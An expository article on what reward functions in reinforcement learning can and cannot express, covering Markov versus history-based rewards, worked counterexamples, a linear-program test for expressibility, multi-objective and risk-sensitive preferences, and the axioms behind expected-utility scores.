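# What reward functions can express, and what a learner given them will learn

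## What does it mean for a reward function to express a preference?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that scores what it does. The rule that assigns this number is the reward function. A programmer who wants an office robot to fetch coffee writes a reward function that gives reward for delivered coffee, rather than writing out the robot's movements. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's behaviour so that it collects more reward.

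This way of working raises two questions that are easy to confuse. Expressivity concerns which preferences about behaviour some reward function can represent, whether or not anyone can find that function or learn from it. Learnability concerns whether a given learner, with data and computing power that someone could supply, ends up with behaviour that serves the preference.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

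The standard model divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes the situation. The robot's state might be its position and whether it is holding a full cup. The agent takes an action, such as rolling down the corridor, and ends up in a new state. The same action can lead to different states, because wheels slip and doors close, so the model gives each possible new state a probability, called a transition probability. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A process with this property is called Markov, and the whole model (states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards) is called a Markov decision process.

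A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, whereas a history-based reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in each situation. When the agent follows a policy it produces a trajectory, one full sequence of states and actions; the part that has already happened is the history. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

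$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives at the third step adds 0.81 to the return. Because chance affects what happens, the same policy can produce different trajectories. The usual measure of a policy $\pi$ is therefore its value $V^{\pi}(s_0)$, the average return it would earn from a given starting state $s_0$.

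Suppose a shortcut gets the coffee to the desk at the third step, but one time in five the robot gets stuck on the way and delivers nothing. A longer route takes five steps and never fails. With a reward of 1 for delivery and a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut's value is 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648, and the longer route's is slightly higher, at 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. With a discount factor of 0.8, the values are about 0.51 for the shortcut and 0.41 for the longer route, so the shortcut is better. Which route is preferred therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the reward function.

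### The reward hypothesis

The general claim about goals behind this method is called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum, over time, of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a statement he made in 2004. If the hypothesis is right, then for any goal, one could assign rewards so that pursuing the goal and maximising their expected total would be the same thing, even if a person with that goal isn't actually adding up rewards.

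For a reward function to express a preference, everything that matters, such as speed, politeness and spilled coffee, must be measured on one scale. The values of what happens at different times must combine by addition, and a gamble must be worth the average value of its outcomes, however bad the worst one is.

Bowling and colleagues pair the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. Skalse and Abate reject the hypothesis in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as one of three assumptions that the field should relax.

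But the hypothesis is too vague to prove or refute until someone defines what a goal is and what it means for a reward function to capture one.

### Alice, Bob and three senses of "express"

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) approach this question with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind, and she writes a reward function for Bob, a learning agent that maximises whatever reward it receives, hoping that Bob will learn to do the task. This raises two questions, what a task is and which signal can convey it to Bob. Abel and colleagues treat reward as a possible answer only to the second. Alice's task exists before she writes down any number, and she may understand it in far more detail than Bob could ever perceive.

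If we distinguish the task from the reward signal, we can ask whether a reward function captures the task correctly. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare the relation between signal and task to the relation between a sentence and its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. It gets its meaning from the preference between policies that it helps determine, and different numbers can express the same preference. For example, if Alice doubles every reward, the value of every policy doubles and no comparison between policies changes.

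What form does Alice's preference take? Abel and colleagues consider three, and each gives "express" a different sense.

- Alice may divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses the division if all the acceptable policies share the highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one: $V^{\pi_g}(s_0) = V^{\pi_{g'}}(s_0) > V^{\pi_b}(s_0)$ for all acceptable $\pi_g$, $\pi_{g'}$ and all unacceptable $\pi_b$. (A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, so long as each of them beats every unacceptable one.) When only one policy is acceptable, this amounts to making the wanted policy the single best one.
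- Alice may rank policies, with some great, some tolerable and some to avoid at all costs. The ranking can be partial, which means that she need not compare every pair. A reward function expresses it if the values of the policies fall in the order she gave.
- Alice may rank trajectories of some fixed length. A reward function expresses this ranking if the returns of the trajectories fall in her order. She can then care about the way in which Bob reaches a goal, for instance by preferring to see it reached safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty.

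The case of acceptable policies needs a strict inequality because a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, including the one Alice wants. If "express" meant only that the wanted policy is among the best, this reward function would express every task.

Alice may care how a reward function ranks the policies below the best one, as well as which policy is best. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which has one wall, one square on fire and one goal square. Reaching either the fire or the goal ends the run. Suppose that moves never misfire and that Alice gives a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The best policies take a shortest route to the goal. If she changes the reward for the fire to 0, the same policies are best, but a robot that walks into the fire now scores the same as one that stands at the start forever.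 Alice surely does not think those equally bad. The ranking of the worse policies matters to anyone who expects Bob to end up with something short of the best policy, and that includes most people who train agents.

A ranking of trajectories can also fail to determine which policy is better. In the office, the robot might deliver the coffee on time, deliver it late, or spill it. Returns of 10, 6 and 0 put these trajectories in the right order, and so do returns of 10, 4 and 0. A hasty policy that is on time half the time and spills the coffee the other half has a value of 5 under both sets of returns. A cautious policy that is always late has a value of 6 under the first set and 4 under the second, so which policy is better depends on which set is used. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, so that Alice's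 ranking includes the risks from the start.

### A robot that should bring coffee when asked

*Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, gives an example of a preference that is hard to express with a Markov reward. A robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier.

Suppose the state records the robot's position, whether it is carrying a cup, and whether there is fresh coffee on the desk. On Monday someone asks for coffee, and the robot goes to the machine, fills a cup and puts it on the desk. On Tuesday nobody asks, but the robot makes the same trip. Alice wants the delivery to get a reward of 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. A Markov reward function must give both deliveries the same reward, because it depends only on the state, the action and the next state, which are the same on both days. The request is part of the history, but the state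 doesn't record it.

The problem is that this state doesn't record whether a request for coffee is still outstanding. Suppose a lamp on the desk came on with each request and stayed lit until the coffee arrived. If the state included the lamp, the current state would be enough to determine whether the reward was due. A memory inside the robot could serve the same purpose. The missing information also limits the policy, because a robot that chooses its actions from the current state alone cannot act on a request that the state doesn't record.

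Alice's rule for rewarding the robot is not Markov, but a different reward function that is Markov might still put the policies in the order she wants. For example, if the robot could produce the coffee in a single action at the moment of the request, and the state at that moment included the request, Alice could reward that action in that state without referring to the past. Whether such a reward function exists depends on the environment and on the sense of "express".

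The coffee example belongs to a wide class of preferences about a stretch of behaviour rather than a single moment. Bacchus and colleagues mention responses that must come within a deadline and safety constraints that must hold throughout.

### Five questions about one reward function

Suppose Alice knows what she wants from the coffee robot. People who argue about whether reward can capture a value often fail to distinguish five questions she might ask next.

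The question of expressivity is whether a suitable reward function exists. This is a mathematical question, and it has a yes-or-no answer once we fix the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the kind of reward function allowed and the sense of "express". The answer doesn't depend on a learner. Abel and colleagues prove that for Markov rewards the answer is sometimes no. Abel and Ho add that we can also ask about a goal representation's computation, generalisation and efficiency of learning.

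Alice may be unable to write down a reward function even if it exists. She might try "reward any delivery that comes after a request", but then a single request on Monday morning would earn the robot a reward for every cup of coffee it delivers for the rest of the week. "Reward the first delivery after each request" is closer to what she wants. This rule is about as simple as such rules get, and most of what people want is harder to put a number on. Littman and colleagues, quoted by Abel and colleagues, give the examples of scuffing a wall and dropping a clean fork. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the designer's true reward function is too complex to write out exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that approximates it.

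The sample complexity of learning from a reward function is the amount of experience a learner needs to come close to the best policy with high probability. Abel and colleagues, crediting Sorg, distinguish two purposes of reward. It defines the task, and it can also guide the agent so that it learns the task quickly. A reward given only when requested coffee is on the desk may define the task perfectly but provide no guidance along the way. A robot that starts by moving at random could wander for a very long time before its first reward. Abel and colleagues deliberately leave the second purpose out of their analysis, so their results on expressivity don't apply to it.

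*Will the training method reach the good policy?* More experience does not always help. In the two-route example, the shortcut is better when the discount factor is 0.8. But a robot that finds the longer route first, and stops trying alternatives because that route works, will never discover the shortcut, however many cups it delivers. The robot's software may also be unable to represent the good policy, as happens whenever the robot has no memory and the state does not record the request.

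A policy trained with a correct reward function may still not behave as intended in new situations. Suppose a robot is rewarded for fetching coffee when asked, and during training it gets one request every day, always at nine in the morning. A policy of fetching coffee when asked and a policy of fetching coffee at nine would earn identical rewards. The reward function is correct, because it would have given no reward for an unrequested cup at nine, but that case never came up in training. Once training has ended, the reward no longer changes the policy, so the robot goes on doing whatever it has learned.

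Which of the two policies it has learned depends on its inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980, in a passage quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. If the robot's learning algorithm favours rules that use few and simple inputs, it will probably learn to follow the clock, because the clock is one clean number while a spoken request is a noisy stretch of sound. If the same robot has no clock but has a ready-made speech recogniser that switches on a single "coffee requested" signal, it will learn to respond to requests. Both versions of the robot can collect full reward throughout training, but they will behave differently the first time somebody asks for coffee at eleven.

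## What can a reward on the current state not express?

If Alice wants one particular policy, a Markov reward can almost always express it. She gives a reward of 0 for the action she wants in each state and −1 for any other action. The policy she wants then earns 0, and any policy that chooses a different action in a state the robot visits earns less.

A Markov reward function can fail to express what Alice wants when she accepts several policies or wants to rank them. Abel and colleagues prove that for each form of preference they consider (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, a ranking of trajectories), there is some task in some environment that no Markov reward function expresses. Abel and Ho overstate the result for sets of acceptable policies when they say that every finite environment has such a task. In an environment with a single state, Alice can express any set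 she likes by giving 1 for each action she accepts and 0 for the rest.

### Always move in the same direction

Suppose a robot moves on a grid, one cell per step, and the state is the cell it occupies. Alice wants it to keep moving in the same direction, but she doesn't care which. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down.

If each run starts in a random cell, "always left" can have the highest value only if left is a best action in every cell. The same goes for the other three directions, so all four actions must be best in every cell. That makes every policy optimal, including one that moves in circles. On a 3×3 grid, 262,144 policies would be optimal, but Alice wanted only four to be.

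Skalse and Abate (2024) give the general condition in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if we can list allowed actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from those lists. This is because an action's value in a state depends on the reward it brings now and the best the robot can do afterwards, and neither depends on how the robot got there. The condition also rules out a preference for randomness. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because each of the three moves would have to be optimal, and then playing rock every time would be just as good.

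This example depends on the random start. If the robot always starts in the centre and never slips, Alice can infer from its position which direction it has been moving in, so she can penalise turns. An example from Abel and colleagues works even with a fixed start. A robot starts in the corner of a grid with an obstacle in the middle, and it should go all the way round, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through every cell of the ring, so both moves must be optimal in every cell. A robot that moves back and forth forever between two neighbouring cells is then optimal too.

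Alice could reward only clockwise moves, and the best policy would be one she accepts. The counterclockwise policy, which she also accepts, would then not be optimal, so the policy-improvement theorem guarantees that we can change its action in some single cell without lowering its value. With that change the robot no longer gets round, so a policy that fails the task ranks level with or above the counterclockwise one. If she rewards only counterclockwise moves, the same happens to the clockwise policy. Whichever Markov reward she chooses, some failing policy does at least as well as one of the two she accepts.

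### Each action in exactly one state

A simple counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions. The agent starts on the left, and either action always moves it to the other state. Each policy is named by its action on the left followed by its action on the right, so policy 12 takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. Alice wants each action chosen in exactly one state, so 12 and 21 are acceptable while 11 and 22 are not.

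Because the agent switches sides whatever it does, its visits don't depend on its policy. Counting later visits at a discount, it visits the left state $d_L = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$ times and the right state $d_R = \gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ times. With $\gamma = 0.9$ these are about 5.26 and 4.74. The value of a policy is then

$$V(ij) = d_L\, r(\text{left}, i) + d_R\, r(\text{right}, j).$$

If we add the values of 11 and 22, each of the four possible rewards appears once. The same is true if we add the values of 12 and 21. Therefore

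$$V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21).$$

If 12 and 21 both have the highest possible value, $V^*$, the right-hand side is $2V^*$, so the values of 11 and 22 must also add up to $2V^*$. Neither can exceed $V^*$, so both equal it, and the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well.

The task is also inexpressible in the looser sense, which lets acceptable policies differ in value so long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. If 12 and 21 each had a higher value than both 11 and 22, the right-hand side of the equation would be larger than the left. The equation also rules out the corresponding ranking of policies, and the same sum over two-step trajectories rules out the ranking of trajectories. The *Appendix* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues adds that no other choice of transition probabilities or discount factor makes the task expressible.

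The looser sense does help with a slightly different task, in which Alice objects only to 22. If 11, 12 and 21 all have the same value, then by the equation 22 has it too, so the task can't be expressed in the strict sense. But if she gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, every acceptable policy has a higher value than the unacceptable one. The values are 10 for 11, about 5.26 for 12, about 4.74 for 21 and 0 for 22.

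In the grid and the two-state task, the current state doesn't include what the agent did before. A reward that could depend on the previous action would express both tasks.

### A state the agent never visits

In a modified version of the two-state environment, action 2 on the left keeps the agent on the left. Alice wants only policy 21. But the agent never reaches the right-hand state under either 21 or 22, so the two policies produce the same behaviour and every reward function gives them the same value.

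Memory doesn't help here, because the histories don't differ. Alice's preference can still be meaningful. If the right-hand state stands for "someone has fallen over in the corridor", Alice may care a lot about what the robot would do there, even if nobody falls over while she is training it. Many people would say that her preference is empty, though, and Abel and colleagues note that one of the axioms in Silviu Pitis's work on rational preferences excludes it.

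### Finding a reward function, or showing that there is none

Given a task and a fully known environment, Alice can find out whether a suitable reward function exists. For each policy $\pi$, she can calculate a list of numbers, $\rho^{\pi}$, giving the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of each reward times the matching number, $V^{\pi}(s_0) = R \cdot \rho^{\pi}$. Only the rewards are unknown, so each of Alice's requirements becomes a linear equation or inequality in the rewards.

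That makes the search a linear program, a problem in which one makes a linear quantity as large as possible under linear constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm that Abel and colleagues give works like this:

1. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value.
2. Require each of them to beat the unacceptable policies by at least a margin $\epsilon$.
3. Make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. (The rewards need some fixed range, because doubling every reward would double the margin.)
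4. If the largest margin is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise report that no reward function exists.

In the two-state task, the values of 11 and 22 must each be at least $\epsilon$ below $V^*$, so their sum must be at least $2\epsilon$ below $2V^*$. But their sum is exactly $2V^*$, so the largest margin is zero, and the algorithm correctly reports failure.

Comparing every acceptable policy with every unacceptable one would take far too long, because 20 states and 4 actions already give over a trillion deterministic policies. The algorithm checks only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. In this example, only 60 policies differ from each acceptable policy in one state.

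Constraining the fringe is enough to make every acceptable policy worth more than every unacceptable one. Any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time, never lowering its value, until it is optimal. The optimal policy must be acceptable, since otherwise improving an acceptable policy in the same way would lead to a fringe policy worth at least as much, which the constraints forbid. So the unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe as it improves. It is therefore worth no more than some fringe policy, and every acceptable policy is worth more than that.

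This keeps the number of constraints manageable, and standard methods solve linear programs in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Rankings of policies and trajectories lead to similar programs, with a constraint for each comparison Alice makes. But the size of the problem includes her list of acceptable policies or comparisons, which can be enormous. The speed also depends on allowing rewards to be any number. If they can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward function that fits a ranking of policies is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

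Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that if a designer finds no reward on the current state can express a task, this can be a sign that the state leaves out something the task needs.

### One task in several environments

Alice may not know exactly which environment her robot will work in. Even if each possible environment has a reward function that expresses her task, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

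The proof uses two environments, X and Y, in which a coin toss first puts the agent in state A or state B. In X, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In Y, these effects are reversed. The acceptable policies take action 1 in A and action 2 in B. In X, such a policy ends up in A and stays there, so a reward of 1 for A and −1 for B expresses the task. In Y, it ends up in B, so the rewards have to be swapped, and no single reward on states alone can express the task in both environments.

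This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If Alice can reward actions too, she can succeed in both X and Y by giving a reward of 1 for action 1 in A and for action 2 in B. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for richer Markov rewards, and for rankings we can construct one with rewards on state and action. In the earlier example with left and right states, suppose Alice ranks 22 top and 11 bottom, with 12 and 21 tied in between. Let $x$ be the extra reward for action 2 over action 1 on the left, and $y$ the extra reward on the right. When the agent always switches sides, the tie requires $5.26x = 4.74y$. If a coin toss decides the next state instead, the discounted visits to left and right are 5.5 and 4.5, and the tie requires $5.5x = 4.5y$. Each equation has positive solutions that give Alice's ranking, but only $x = y = 0$ satisfies both. All four policies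 then tie, so no single reward gives her ranking in both cases.

If Alice can list the possible environments, she can put the constraints for all of them into one linear program and look for a reward function that suits every one. This is harder when the range of environments is open-ended. Skalse and Abate discuss instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", which concern what the robot could do rather than what it does. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward function can express this, for instance by penalising every state from which the robot can't return, but no single reward function expresses it in all environments. To list the penalised states, Alice would also need to know already what she hoped the robot would learn about the environment.

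### How common are inexpressible tasks?

Abel and colleagues tested this on small environments, which by default had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the linear program on each. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible. Clearly more sets were expressible in the looser sense than in the strict one.

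The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies grew. It also fell as the acceptable policies became more "spread out", meaning they disagreed with each other in more states. To vary the spread, the authors started from one random policy and made others by tossing a weighted coin at each state to decide whether to replace its action. They warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

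Skalse and Abate's condition may explain both trends. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 possible pairs. If every policy visits every state, a pair is expressible only when its members differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10%. There are seven ways to choose a non-empty list of allowed actions in each state, so only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets of any size are expressible in the strict sense.

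The experiment suggests that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to a few contrived examples. But these shares don't measure how likely a real designer is to run into trouble. Almost all of the sets in the experiment are arbitrary collections of policies that nobody would ask for, while many tasks people do ask for come as a list of allowed actions in each state.

### What the theorems assume

The results concern finite environments, deterministic policies and deterministic Markov rewards. They assume that the discount factor is part of the environment and that only a policy's value, or a trajectory's return, from the starting state matters. But the two-state task is inexpressible for every discount factor, and it remains so if Alice compares the policies' values in every state rather than just the first.

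Most importantly, the theorems leave out how reward affects learning, so a learner may never find an acceptable policy even with a reward function that the linear program returns. (Abel and colleagues did train a simple learner on one such reward function, which bears on the speed of learning.) A learner can also do what someone wants when no reward function expresses that preference. If a reward makes both directions round the ring equally good, a robot that happens to start out clockwise may well keep going clockwise, as Alice wanted, even though the reward doesn't express her preference.

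### Using several scores instead of one

Some preferences seem to involve several quantities. Suppose the coffee robot serves two floors, each with its own reward function, and Alice judges it by whichever floor gets the worse service. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way as a rule for combining several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, that excludes judging by the worst score, giving one score absolute priority over another, and maximising one score once another has reached a threshold. A single Markov reward can't express Alice's rule because the best next delivery depends on which floor has had less coffee so far, and the current state doesn't record that.

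Attitudes to risk can also be impossible to express. Alice might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or 0 on the toss of a coin, although the gamble's average is 5.5. Economists usually represent such caution with a scale on which each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, a new Markov reward that keeps all trajectories in their old order can only stretch or shift the scale of returns, so it can't make each extra unit count for less. Their proof considers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each ending, Alice could express her caution by attaching whatever number she liked to each ending.

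What if the agent receives several rewards and has to meet a threshold on each? Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that this is enough to separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has exactly the same expected visits and actions as an unacceptable one. (The proviso excludes preferences about states the agent never visits.)

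The two-state task needs only two rewards. Action 2 earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and action 1 earns 0 under both. The thresholds are 2 for the first and −8 for the second, so meeting both requires the discounted number of times the agent takes action 2 to be between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, that number is 0 for policy 11, about 4.74 for 12, about 5.26 for 21 and 10 for 22, so only 12 and 21 pass.

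The proof treats each policy's list $\rho^{\pi}$ as a point in space. A single reward with a threshold defines a flat surface, and it works if that surface separates the acceptable points from the unacceptable ones. This is impossible in the two-state task, because the midpoint between 11 and 22 is also the midpoint between 12 and 21. Each additional reward adds another surface. Deterministic policies are at the corners of the region that contains all the points, and a corner is never a mixture of other points, so one surface can always separate one unacceptable policy from the acceptable ones. In the worst case Alice needs as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding these rewards.

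The guarantee doesn't cover randomized policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has an expected discounted count of 5 for action 2, which is well within the limits. Its point lies halfway between those of 12 and 21, so it meets any set of thresholds that they both meet, even though it will often take the same action in both states.

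## What does adding history to the state make expressible?

Thresholds on average counts can't detect the coin-tossing agent in the two-state task, but its history shows that it isn't doing what Alice wants, so a history-based reward can penalise it. If every run has a fixed length, such a reward can express any score Alice might give to whole trajectories.

### Paying for the whole trajectory at the end

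Suppose each run lasts $H$ steps, and Alice assigns a number $U(\tau)$ to every possible trajectory $\tau$, with higher numbers for trajectories she likes better. She can turn these numbers into a reward function as follows:

1. Let the state be the history. The next state is then the current history plus the latest action and its result, so its probability depends only on the current state and action.
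2. Pay nothing during the $H$ steps.
3. On a closing step that ends the run, pay $U(\tau)/\gamma^H$. By then the state is the complete trajectory, so this reward depends only on the current state and is Markov.

Discounting multiplies the final payment by $\gamma^H$, so the return is exactly $U(\tau)$. The value of a policy is the average score of the trajectories it produces:

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{\tau} P^{\pi}(\tau)\, U(\tau).$$

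For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps, the reward for a trajectory with a score of 1 is about 2.87, which discounting reduces to 1.

So every ranking of fixed-length trajectories has a reward function, including the rankings that no Markov reward on the original states can express. Alice numbers the trajectories from least to most preferred and uses the numbers as $U$. If her ranking is partial, she can first rank the remaining pairs in any way that doesn't create a cycle.

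Alice doesn't have to wait until the end to give reward. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for each step as the change in the score, $r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $h \cdot t$ is that history with step $t$ added. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, whatever scores she gives to unfinished histories. But an agent would generally need to remember its entire past to compute such a reward.

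### Does this solve the earlier counterexamples?

In the two-state task, let $U$ be 1 if the agent always takes one action on the left and the other on the right, and 0 otherwise. Policies 12 and 21 then have value 1, and policies 11 and 22 have value 0. The two pairs no longer need the same total value, because "right, after action 1" and "right, after action 2" are now separate states with separate rewards.

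An agent that tosses a coin at every step scores 1 only if its actions alternate, which has a 2 in 1,024 chance over ten steps. An agent that tosses a coin once, and then repeats either 12 or 21 for the whole run, scores 1 every time. On average both agents take each action in each state equally often, so every Markov reward on the original states gives them the same expected return.

For the robot that should keep moving in the same direction, Alice sets $U$ to 1 for trajectories without a turn and 0 for all others. "Always left" and "always up" then have a value of 1, and moving in circles has a value of 0. She doesn't need the full history for this task, because she can subtract a point for every turn if the state records only the robot's cell and its previous move.

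Adding history still doesn't let Alice reward or penalise what the robot would do in a state it never visits, because $U$ gives the same value to any two policies that produce the same trajectory. She would have to change the environment so that some trajectories include that state, perhaps by asking a colleague to lie down in the corridor now and then.

### A value is always an average

Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between policy A and policy B. Its value is halfway between the values of A and B, because it follows each policy in half of its runs. So no score on trajectories can make the coin-tossing robot better than both A and B, or worse than both.

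Some preferences require that. Alice might be happy with five cups of coffee every day or with ten, but dislike not knowing which to expect. She then wants low variance, and a random mixture of the two policies is worse than either. She might also want a security robot to be unpredictable (to have high entropy), so that choosing between two routes at random is better than taking either route every night. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of wanting a trajectory to occur with at least some threshold probability, and not caring how far above the threshold it is. Any score that rewards the trajectory makes a probability of 1 better than a probability of 0.5, even if both meet the threshold.

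The same problem affects a stricter version of the grid task. Suppose Alice wants the robot to go in the same direction on every run, even though each run starts in a random cell. One policy goes left from the top row and right from the other rows, and another does the reverse. Neither turns during a run. Together, these two policies produce the same trajectories as "always left" and "always right", with the same probabilities. The two pairs therefore have the same total value under any score, so Alice can't make both consistent policies better than both of the others.

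She can get round this by treating many runs as one long trajectory. A month's history shows which way the robot went each day, or how often the security robot changed its route, and $U$ can depend on that. But $U$ then scores what happened during the month, rather than the probabilities that produced it.

Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which memory solves part of the problem. The agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose a designer scores each policy by its mean return minus a large multiple of its variance. The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so the total is always 1. A policy without memory can't do that, but if the state includes the first reward, an ordinary reward function can make choosing the opposite optimal.

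Even with history in the state, a reward function still can't express the designer's ranking of the other policies. Suppose the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the penalty is three times the variance. The best policy then scores 1, and always choosing 1 scores 0.75. A policy that chooses 1 after a 0, and after a 1 chooses 1 again two-thirds of the time, scores about 0.67. This policy is a random mixture of the other two, so its expected return under any reward function would lie between theirs, not below both.

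### The four axioms behind an average score

What if Alice has no numbers, and knows only which gambles over trajectories she prefers to which? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a suitable score exists if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms. For any gambles A, B and C:

- **Completeness:** Alice prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
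- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) applies this theorem to runs of a fixed length. A history-based reward can express a preference over gambles on trajectories if and only if it satisfies the four axioms. The theorem supplies the score, and the construction above turns that score into a reward.

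They also give an example of a preference that breaks the axioms because it treats a risk as unacceptable. Suppose Alice considers any chance of injuring someone unacceptable. She ranks every gamble with such a chance below every gamble without one, and compares two risky gambles only by how likely an injury is. Among safe gambles, she prefers on-time coffee to late coffee. If both carry the same chance of injury, however, she is indifferent between them, which violates independence. She also violates continuity, because she prefers late coffee without a risk of injury to on-time coffee with any such risk, however small, so no level of risk would make her indifferent between the two.

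In a particular environment, a large penalty may still be enough. Suppose coffee is worth between 0 and 1, and every deterministic policy carries either no risk of injury or a risk of at least one in a million. A penalty of more than a million then ranks every safe policy above every risky one. The theorem is stricter because it covers every conceivable gamble, including those with much smaller risks and those that no policy could produce.

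If Alice gives up continuity but keeps the other axioms, she can use a list of scores in strict order of priority, where the second score matters only if the first is tied. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) characterises such lists for Markov decision processes and gives a condition under which the reward needs two numbers rather than one. Its results assume that preferences are memoryless.

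### The fifth axiom, which memory makes unnecessary

The four axioms allow the reward to depend on everything that has happened. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let $t \cdot A$ mean that the step $t$ happens first and the gamble A follows. The axiom requires a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for each possible step $t$, such that for all gambles A and B

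$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $\sim$ means that Alice is indifferent between the two sides. This is easier to read in terms of scores:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr).$$

A step at the beginning can shrink the difference between two futures, or erase it if $\gamma(t) = 0$, but it can't reverse their ranking.

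The reward function follows almost immediately. If B is the empty history, with a score of 0, the equation becomes $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$. Let the reward $r(t)$ be $u(t)$, the score of the step on its own. Applying the equation again to each later step gives

$$u = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3) + \cdots$$

This is an ordinary return, except that the discount may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that the converse also holds: a preference has a Markov reward of this kind if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. (Abel and colleagues, and Skalse and Abate, assume a constant discount factor, so their results answer a slightly different question.)

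Alice's preferences in the two-state task violate the fifth axiom. After action 1 on the left, she prefers action 2 on the right, but after action 2 on the left, she prefers action 1. Whichever of these two futures she prefers on its own, one of the first steps reverses that preference.

Once the state records the previous action, the two futures start from different states and the axiom no longer requires Alice to rank them the same way. Bowling and colleagues suggest a version of the axiom for a designer whose states include a small machine that tracks the relevant events. If the state contains the full history, the fifth axiom isn't needed, but the other four still are.

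### Which of Skalse and Abate's limits remain?

Skalse and Abate found that Markov rewards can't express most multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. Adding history to the state helps with some of the multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks, but hardly at all with the modal ones.

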